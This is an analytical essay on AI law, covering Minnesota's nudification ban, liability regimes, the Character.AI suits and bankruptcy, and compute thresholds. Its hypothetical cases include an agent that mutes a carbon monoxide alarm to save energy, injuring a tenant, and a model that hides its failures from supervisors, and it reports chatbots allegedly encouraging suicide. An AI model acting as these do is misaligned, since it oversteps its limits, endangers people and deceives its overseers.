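The ban has no exception for consent. If an adult uses an AI tool to make a nude image from a photograph of herself, the provider breaches the ban, even if she never shows anyone the result. The state replies that she can take a nude photograph instead. That works in most such cases, but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction.

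Leaving consent out makes the law easier to enforce. A provider cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph consented, and if consent were a defence, every nudification app could add a box for users to tick to confirm that she had. Fewer than half of the apps in one study asked about consent, according to material that the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN gave legislators.

The definition of an intimate part also extends beyond nudity to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI says the ban could therefore cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of people in swimwear. The state largely accepts the point about swimwear. It argues in its memorandum that the ban should apply when a tool alters an image of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo, because that person did not choose to appear that way. But by the same reasoning, the ban covers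 an online shop that lets a customer upload a photograph of herself to see how a bikini would look.

xAI's complaint included satirical pictures of Donald Trump and Elon Musk in scant clothing, according to MPR News (2026), and it argued that an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers could also be a violation. The state answers that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would believe it. Yet the same memorandum suggests using Photoshop to turn a politician into a shirtless strongman, advice that nobody would need if the exemption were secure.

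These examples don't show that the law is overbroad in the constitutional sense, and the state fairly objects that xAI gave no figures for how many protected images the ban would cover. The state's own evidence is also incomplete. Legislators heard an estimate that Grok had produced 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The images of children are the clearest case for the ban, but the estimate doesn't show how many of the adults were real people who had refused consent.

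### Ways around the ban

The most obvious way around the ban is the law's exemption for services that require a user's "technical skill". The law defines this as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in directing, shaping or controlling the output. The exemption protects ordinary photo-editing software. A nudification app could try to qualify by replacing its single button with brushes, sliders and a page of settings. The state says the ban targets tools so automatic that the human contribution is irrelevant, and a court could disregard controls that make no real difference. A model that users download and run themselves is a harder case, because it may take skill to install but none to use.

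A provider could also print "AI-generated" across every picture and argue, as with Christopher Kohls's labelled parody under Minnesota's election law, that no reasonable person would believe a labelled nude was real. A publisher could make a similar argument under the federal Act. A label protects voters from deception but does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing the picture around, so a requirement of realism suits sexual deepfakes less well than election deepfakes. Legislators could close this gap by requiring courts to disregard labels.

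Providers can also withdraw from Minnesota. xAI told the court it would suspend features for users there to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Suspending the features would comply with the law, although users could get around the suspension by disguising their location. An anonymous operator abroad has less reason to comply than a company with assets in the United States. The law lets courts hear a victim's lawsuit if she lives in Minnesota, but she may never collect damages from such an operator.

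### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in an *Order* of 31 July, refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, a delay that "suggests that harm is not immediate".

The Justice Department then filed a statement in the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

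On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction. He again relied on xAI's delay, found no irreparable harm, and wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether the law is constitutional or, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, discuss xAI's chances of winning on that question. A few days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

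The Eighth Circuit disagreed. On 2 October it put the law on hold while the appeal continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). In February, the same court had turned away Mary Franson's challenge to the election deepfake law because she had waited sixteen months. The judges may have thought a three-month delay more excusable, or they may have doubts about the law itself.

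The appeal may depend on whether the ban regulates speech at all. Minnesota argues that the ban regulates what a tool can do, much as a law against selling lock picks regulates burglary equipment, and that only Grok's users could be speaking. If the court accepts this, the state avoids strict scrutiny. But if users create the images, a provider might later claim protection under Section 230, the federal law that defeated California's rule for platforms. Minnesota's ban expressly leaves Section 230 intact.

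### Why sexual deepfake laws meet less resistance

Courts have ruled against election deepfake laws in Hawaii, California and Montana. Laws against publishing sexual images without consent have fared better in court. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), for example, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law on real images. The attorney general's memorandum overstates the ruling by citing it as showing that such images are constitutionally unprotected. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law met that standard.

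Consent explains much of the difference. A democracy cannot let politicians decide who may mock them, so a candidate's refusal of consent has little bearing on whether a fake deserves protection. Appearing naked in public is a private choice, so a person's refusal should normally settle the matter. The federal Act also excludes matters of public concern, so it does not cover most political speech.

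The alternatives that defeated Hawaii's law are also less effective against sexual deepfakes. Fact-checkers can correct a false quotation, but telling people that a nude picture is fake does not undo the humiliation. A court would therefore find it harder to conclude that counterspeech is an adequate remedy.

The privacy argument is less straightforward for fakes than for real photographs, because a deepfake reveals no true secret. Its victim loses control over how others see her body, which is a serious injury but not quite the same as the one in *Casillas*. Courts may still accept the comparison with real photographs for a law like the federal Act, which punishes people who publish such images without consent.

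Minnesota's ban on tools lacks most of these advantages. It applies whether or not the person consented, it has no exception for matters of public concern, and it defines intimate parts so widely that xAI can use politicians as examples in its case. An exception for matters of public concern and a narrower list of body parts would remove many of those examples without making the provider's liability depend on what users intended. An exception for consent would be riskier, because providers would have to take users' word that the person had consented.

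## Harm as a trigger: AI liability

Minnesota's nudification ban lets the person in the picture sue, but only over a kind of tool that legislators had already seen and defined. General liability law applies once someone has suffered harm, whether or not legislators have defined the tool in question. The claimant must then prove who is liable for the harm, which is often hard when an AI system is involved. Recent proposals either make this easier to prove or protect some developers from such claims.

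### The muted alarm

Tarn, a fictional developer, trains a general-purpose model. Hobday, a small firm, uses the model to build an agent that runs the heating and appliances in rented houses. A landlord, Colin Reeve, installs the agent and tells it to cut the energy bill. His boiler has a cracked flue that leaks carbon monoxide, and an alarm switches on an extractor fan whenever the gas builds up. The agent detects that the fan adds to the bill at night, classes the alarm as a nuisance and mutes it. Reeve's tenant, Ana Duarte, is hospitalized with carbon monoxide poisoning and suffers lasting memory damage. Her losses total $400,000.

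Reeve says he asked for lower bills and never mentioned the alarm. Hobday says it told the model not to touch safety equipment, and that Reeve ignored a message advising him to get the boiler checked. Tarn says its terms forbid customers from letting the model control safety equipment without human supervision.

In a negligence claim, Duarte must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her injury. Her easiest claim is against Reeve, who had skipped the boiler's annual service. A claim against Hobday is harder, but she can argue that a careful firm would have blocked the agent's access to the alarm instead of relying on a written instruction. Against Tarn, she must establish what a careful developer does to stop a model from disabling alarms, a question with few settled answers. She must then prove, using evidence that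 is mostly in Tarn's files, that Tarn did less and that doing more would have prevented the accident.

Product liability depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Duarte must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In the United States, a defect can lie in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. Many states accept a design claim only if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, so in practice the test is close to negligence. Duarte could offer a version of the agent without access to alarms as the alternative. Hobday gains little by arguing that the model did not follow its instructions, because Hobday sold the finished agent. Tarn supplied a component, and American law generally holds a component supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product.

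Strict liability in its purest form requires proof only of harm and its cause. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which probably would not include operating a home-heating agent. But a legislature could make whoever operates an AI agent pay for any harm the agent causes. Duarte would then have to prove only that the agent muted the alarm and that the gas injured her.

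| | Reeve, the user | Hobday, the deployer | Tarn, the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Skipped the boiler service | Left the alarm within the agent's reach | Trained or tested carelessly, and more care would have prevented the accident |
| Product liability | No claim, as he sold nothing | The agent was defective | The model was defective, or Tarn helped design the agent |
| Strict liability | Harm and cause, if the statute treats him as the operator | Harm and cause, if the statute treats it as the operator | Harm and cause, if the statute covers developers |

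The rule for dividing damages among defendants can matter more to Duarte than the rule on fault. Suppose a jury puts 50 percent of the blame on Reeve, 40 percent on Hobday and 10 percent on Tarn, and only Tarn has any money. Duarte collects $40,000 from Tarn in a state where each defendant owes only its own share, but $400,000 in a state with joint and several liability, where she can recover the whole sum from any defendant.

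### Europe: one directive withdrawn, another about to apply

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. Its main device was a presumption of causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output if the claimant showed that:

1. the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage;
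2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output; and
3. the output had caused the damage.

For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always rebut it.

Under the presumption of causation, Duarte would not have had to explain how Hobday's carelessness led a model with billions of parameters to mute an alarm. She would still have had to prove that Hobday was careless, so the presumption would have been a real help, but a smaller one than its name suggests.

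In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Many governments and companies had doubted that the EU needed it alongside a revised Product Liability Directive. The two overlap less than these critics suggested, because product liability doesn't apply to a careless user like Reeve, and the revised directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant whom Marlow's hiring tool wrongly rejected would get no help from the directive and would have to rely on discrimination law or her country's ordinary fault rules.

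EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products put on the market after that date, so an AI agent sold earlier generally remains under rules from 1985 that did not clearly include software. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

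Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that appear later, as long as it still controls the software, for instance through updates.

The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that the claimant still has excessive difficulty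 proving her case, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

Duarte would do fairly well under these rules. An agent that mutes a carbon monoxide alarm while saving electricity has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and if Hobday disputes that, she can ask for its test results. Tarn has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale, though individual countries may remove that defence. The defence would be strong for a behaviour nobody had seen before, but weak if Tarn's own tests had turned up a similar incident.

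### Three American bills

Congress has two AI liability bills before it, and they move the burden in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal claim for harm done by AI systems. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of the bill, explains that the bill treats AI systems as "covered products", which would end the argument about whether software is a product. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four things a claimant could prove against a developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Only the last would impose strict liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, so Hobday's liability would depend on how much it had changed Tarn's model.

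The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by the bill's two sponsors, describes the bill as covering tools capable of "making or facilitating predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", a phrase broad enough to include a spam filter. That breadth would be a serious fault in a labelling law, but it matters less under an outcome trigger, because the maker of a spam filter isn't liable until the filter injures somebody.

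The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue within four years, and that it would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Backdating would help people already injured, but it can't change how careful companies were in the past. The firm expects objections to the backdating on grounds of fairness and due process.

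Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* would instead give developers immunity for errors that an AI system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* says the developer must first publish a model card, which describes the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it should behave. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers have 30 days to update the documents after finding a significant failure, and that they lose immunity for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

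In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) answers the charge of blanket immunity by saying that professionals must still verify the system's output. This works if a doctor can check the output. But if an AI system misreads a scan in a way no competent doctor would notice, the doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient cannot recover damages from either.

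The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models from liability for much larger accidents. The protection would cover "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 to define frontier models, but also includes models whose compute cost more than $100 million. To qualify for protection, the developer must also have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead meet this condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

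SB 3444 therefore combines a threshold trigger, an outcome trigger and an intent trigger. Oddly, this combination makes it harder to hold a careless developer liable when its model kills more people, even though developers have more reason to take care when more lives are at risk. If the model kills 99 people, their families can sue for negligence, but if it kills 100, the families have to prove recklessness.

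The largest developers could easily pay $1 billion, so the shield could deprive victims of compensation. Supporters can fairly say that victims lose less from the shield than it seems, because a company that causes a large enough disaster will be unable to pay anyway. The publishing condition is weak because the bill's synopsis includes a requirement to publish a protocol but none to follow it. Families could still argue that a company that ignored its own protocol was reckless.

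Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported OpenAI's support for the bill in April. PPC Land, a marketing news site, saw this as a change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Despite OpenAI's support, the bill did not pass, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to Illinois General Assembly records.

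| Proposal | What triggers liability | Who has to prove what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Harm caused by fault | Claimant proves fault; court may presume that it caused the output | Withdrawn |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm caused by a defect | Claimant proves defect and cause, with disclosure and presumptions | Adopted; national laws due 9 December |
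| AI LEAD Act | Harm caused by carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | Claimant proves one of them | In committee; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| RISE Act | Harm during professional use, with immunity for the developer | Claimant must defeat the immunity or sue the professional | In committee; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm caused intentionally or recklessly | Claimant proves that state of mind, if the developer has published its documents | Sent back to committee in May |

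### Chatbots in court

American courts have begun applying existing law to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, an important investor, that October, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Claimants commonly plead both because they can still win on strict liability if they fail to prove negligence.

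The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service that delivers words and ideas, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Garcia could use product liability law to challenge the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not the ideas that a character expressed. Conway also rejected the company's request to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* recounts.

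Her distinction works for age checks but is hard to apply to the central complaint. A chatbot that professes love to a teenager is producing content, and it does so as a result of its design and training. Duarte's case would be simpler, since muting an alarm expresses no idea.

Conway made no finding about causation, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Causation would have been the hardest issue at trial. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a special duty or could foresee the death. Defendants can also point to other causes. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, the company replied that he had misused ChatGPT and had shown signs of risk long before he used it. These families have better evidence than most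 people injured by AI have, because chat logs record every message, but the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, counts five lawsuits in the settlement, including Garcia's.

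*Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a new case in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. The article suggests that rulings in such cases could become safety standards in practice. But defendants with a weak case have a strong reason to settle before a court rules.

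### What is left of Character.AI

Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm* describes another suit, which that law firm filed on 13 August 2026 against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The court papers in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also list the high cost of developing the service as a cause, so liability was not the only reason for the bankruptcy.

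*Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a bank approached about 28 potential buyers or investors before the bankruptcy. They liked the product and its users, but the "litigation and regulatory overhang" deterred most of them.

A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against the company. Injured people become unsecured creditors, who share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. States can continue some cases that enforce their laws, but they can't collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy either. Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which sued to protect families, are among the 20 largest unsecured creditors, so families may be sharing the money with those states.

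The known sums are modest. Character.ai had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Disney won the right to a permanent licence to some of the company's technology, and to certain legal claims the company owns, for $20 million, of which it had paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy. Smirks and Pangs won the app itself. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives its bid as more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. That cash, Disney's remaining $12.5 million and the bank balance add up to $96.6 million, before the cost of lawyers, bankers and running the app until the sale.

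Suppose $60 million of this is left for unsecured creditors whose valid claims total $300 million. Each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $2 million. Insurance could add to that, since the company's insurers have reimbursed it for certain settlements, but nobody has published how much coverage remains.

Claimants can't simply pursue the new owner. The court's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". One condition of Smirks and Pangs' first contract, signed in November for $10 million, was a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale closes (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

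Letting the buyer avoid the lawsuits probably increases what families receive, even though it looks unfair to them. A buyer who inherited the lawsuits would pay less or withdraw, as the earlier bidders did, and the sale price goes to the creditors. The losers are people who don't yet know they have a claim. The company told the court that its 163 million users are not creditors, so they would learn about the case from blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who connects a child's illness with the app in 2028 may find that no money is left.

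Her one possible argument rests on a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court in New York let some car owners sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect but hadn't properly notified them of its bankruptcy sale. But that court's decisions don't bind judges in Delaware, and she would have to show that Character Technologies knew, or should have known, of claims like hers.

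Google is a more promising defendant. It isn't bankrupt, and a company's bankruptcy doesn't normally protect its co-defendants. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma case that a Chapter 11 plan can't release third parties from claims unless the claimants consent. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 for a licence to Character.AI's technology, in a deal that bought out the start-up's investors and took its founders back to Google. Garcia sued two months later. By the time an outcome trigger applies, much of a start-up's value may already have gone to other people.

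### Insurers and the word "AI"

Liability insurance is the usual solution when a defendant can't pay. If Hobday has $50,000 in the bank and a $1 million policy, Duarte can recover her losses. But insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy that applies to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to let them offer exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

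An exclusion like this is a use trigger in a private contract, and it is as overbroad as those in public rules. Hobday's insurer would refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI, and Hobday would reply that it arose out of a cracked flue. If the policy excludes the agent and everything the agent touched, a business that uses AI in its ordinary work may have far less insurance than it thinks.

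Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands of claims at once. A house fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Ohio more likely, but if Tarn's model starts muting alarms after an update, it will do so in every house that Hobday serves and perhaps for other firms too. Insurers also have little history on which to base prices. Still, Munich Re has offered AI cover since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a company called Armilla in 2025. They assess a system before they cover it, so an outcome trigger can indirectly lead to an inspection before any harm occurs.

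### Weil's proposal for risks nobody can pay for

Some AI risks are so large that no insurer or developer could cover the damages. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil also wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, and compulsory insurance.

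Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it hide its failures from the people supervising it. The flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 million. The developer has $10 billion, which limits its expected liability to $100,000 and leaves a gap of $9.9 million. The same flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, such as a ruined drug trial, that costs $5 million. To close the gap, a court that hears the drug trial case must award the uncovered expected harm divided by the chance of that case:

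*$9.9 million ÷ 0.01 = $990 million*

The developer can pay this sum, and a 1 percent chance of paying it has an expected cost of $9.9 million. The threat of liability therefore gives the developer the right incentive to fix the flaw before it causes harm.

One objection to the proposal is that nobody knows the chance of disaster. A jury that puts it at 1 in 10,000 would award $9.9 billion, and one that puts it at 1 in a million would award $99 million. Experts in the same trial could easily disagree by that much. Supporters can reply that a regulator deciding whether to allow the model needs the same estimate, and that current law in effect treats the uncovered part of the risk as zero, which is surely wrong. This reply has some force, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can choose a precaution with only a rough idea of the danger.

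American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is 198 times the compensation. The Court has let juries consider harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, but in 2007 it barred them from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Almost everyone at risk from a catastrophe is outside the case. A legislature could reduce the difficulty by setting the payment in a statute and perhaps directing the money to the state, but courts might still review it.

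Insurability is a problem for both parts of the plan. Several states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages. In a liquidation, bankruptcy law also ranks these damages behind ordinary unsecured creditors, so they deter little once a company is close to failure. And insurers that refuse to cover a muted alarm are unlikely to cover a catastrophe. Weil answers that a developer who can't find an insurer for a system perhaps shouldn't release it. That would let insurers decide which systems can be released, and they may refuse cover because they lack data, not because the system is dangerous. One compromise is the American approach to nuclear power, in which reactor operators buy $500 million of private cover for each site and must share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion.

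Liability could also deter too much, which Schwartzstein and Shleifer feared for activities that benefit society more than the firms involved. One reply is that it is better for governments to subsidise useful research directly than to let companies endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But governments don't reliably pay such subsidies, and a jury shocked by a concealed failure may award far too much in damages.

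Developers could also respond by preventing only the small accidents. A filter that keeps the model out of drug trials would save the developer $990 million without changing the model's tendency to hide failures. Weil would reserve the extra damages for accidents that developers can best prevent by also reducing the larger danger. Courts would then have to understand the flaw well enough to tell whether a change corrects it or only prevents one kind of accident.

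### Keeping the claim away from the money

Most ways of evading an outcome trigger stop the claimant from reaching anyone who can pay, while the harm stays the same. Tarn could sell the heating agent through a subsidiary with almost no assets. American courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts unless the parent has abused their legal separation, for example by mixing their money. The EU's revised directive makes this kind of evasion harder. It treats a company that puts its own name or trademark on a product as the manufacturer, so Tarn would have to keep its brand off the agent to avoid liability.

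Contracts are a cheaper way for Tarn to limit its liability. Its terms might cap what Hobday can claim from it and require Hobday to cover any damages Tarn has to pay. They can't bind Duarte, who never agreed to them, but if the gas had injured Reeve, he would face the terms he accepted when he installed the agent. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and the AI LEAD Act would restrict unconscionable waivers.

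Terms of service also commonly require arbitration, a private process with no jury and often no group claims. Rulings are usually unpublished, so later claimants can't learn from them, even when the award is fair. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and had argued that those terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied making the $100 argument.

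Missing records are the hardest gap to close. Suppose Hobday deletes its agent's logs after 30 days, and Duarte is too ill to call a lawyer for three months. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but generally only if it should already have expected a lawsuit. The EU directive covers evidence that a defendant has, so it doesn't help with a log that Hobday never made. Duarte could still ask the court to presume a defect because proving one is technically difficult, but she would first have to show that a defect was likely. A duty to keep logs would help more if courts could presume causation against any company that broke it.

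### When strict liability catches too much

Because strict liability covers careful people as well as careless ones, it can discourage the careful ones from using a safer tool.

Strict liability for AI alone can discourage a clinic from using a system that makes fewer errors than its doctors. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients for cancer. Its doctors miss 30 cases, and courts would find 6 of those misses negligent. An AI system would miss 10. If damages are $1 million per case, the clinic would pay $6 million for the doctors' errors under negligence law. If strict liability applied only to AI, it would pay $10 million for the system's errors. A clinic that considered only damages would keep the doctors, and 20 more patients would go undiagnosed.

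The distortion comes from treating AI more harshly than the people it replaces. Strict liability for both would cost the clinic $30 million with doctors and $10 million with AI, so it would correctly choose AI, but few legislatures would impose strict liability on doctors. Requiring claimants to prove a defect, as the EU directive does, is less drastic. The clinic's supplier would owe nothing for missing a cancer that no reasonable system could have found, but the patient would bear the loss.

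Strict liability is easier to defend where AI creates a new danger. Without Hobday's agent, nobody would have muted the alarm in the middle of the night, so there is no human record to compare the agent's with. Hobday also chose to put the agent in charge of a house with a gas boiler, and Duarte had no say in that decision.

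## Training compute as a trigger

Legislators who worry about disasters too large for any developer to pay for have mostly chosen training compute, measured in FLOP, as their trigger.

### Why legislators chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes the practical advantages of using compute as a trigger. A developer has to plan its use of chips in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts. The total is a single number, so nobody has to argue about whether a model is "powerful". Training a leading model also costs many millions of dollars, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies.

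The main reason, though, was that compute tracked capability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how models make steadily fewer errors in predicting unseen text as training compute increases. Compute is less closely linked to useful or dangerous skills. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. Such jumps are a reason to examine large models before release, but they also mean that nobody can tell from a FLOP count exactly what a model will be able to do.

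Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that 10^26 FLOP was a rough way of picking out the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had identified a particular amount of training compute as dangerous.

### Estimating the compute of one model

For "dense" language models, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the estimate takes one line:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

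Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful historical example because the company published both figures. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

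*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

Meta trained the model with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but well under half the usual American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies can use a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for this model. At top speed, the chips would have done about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross the American threshold. They ran at about 40 percent of top speed, which gives 4.4 × 10^25. The two methods agree fairly well here, but the second depends heavily on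 the share of top speed achieved, which outsiders usually don't know.

### The lines that governments drew

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model and reduce its risks | Duties apply since August 2025 |
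| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Ban on certain investments | Took effect January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus more than $100 million in compute costs | Safety plan and duty of care | Vetoed September 2024 |

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It also required reports about computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the order aimed only at models beyond the frontier of the time. The EU set its threshold low enough to cover some existing models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain in *Beyond FLOPs* that neither the US nor the EU explained its number.

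President Trump revoked the order, but the Treasury still uses compute thresholds to decide which Chinese AI projects American investors may fund.

In the EU, a company must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross 10^25 floating-point operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The law then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the company must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The company can present evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must comply while the Commission decides and cannot use its own safeguards as proof that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies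 up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

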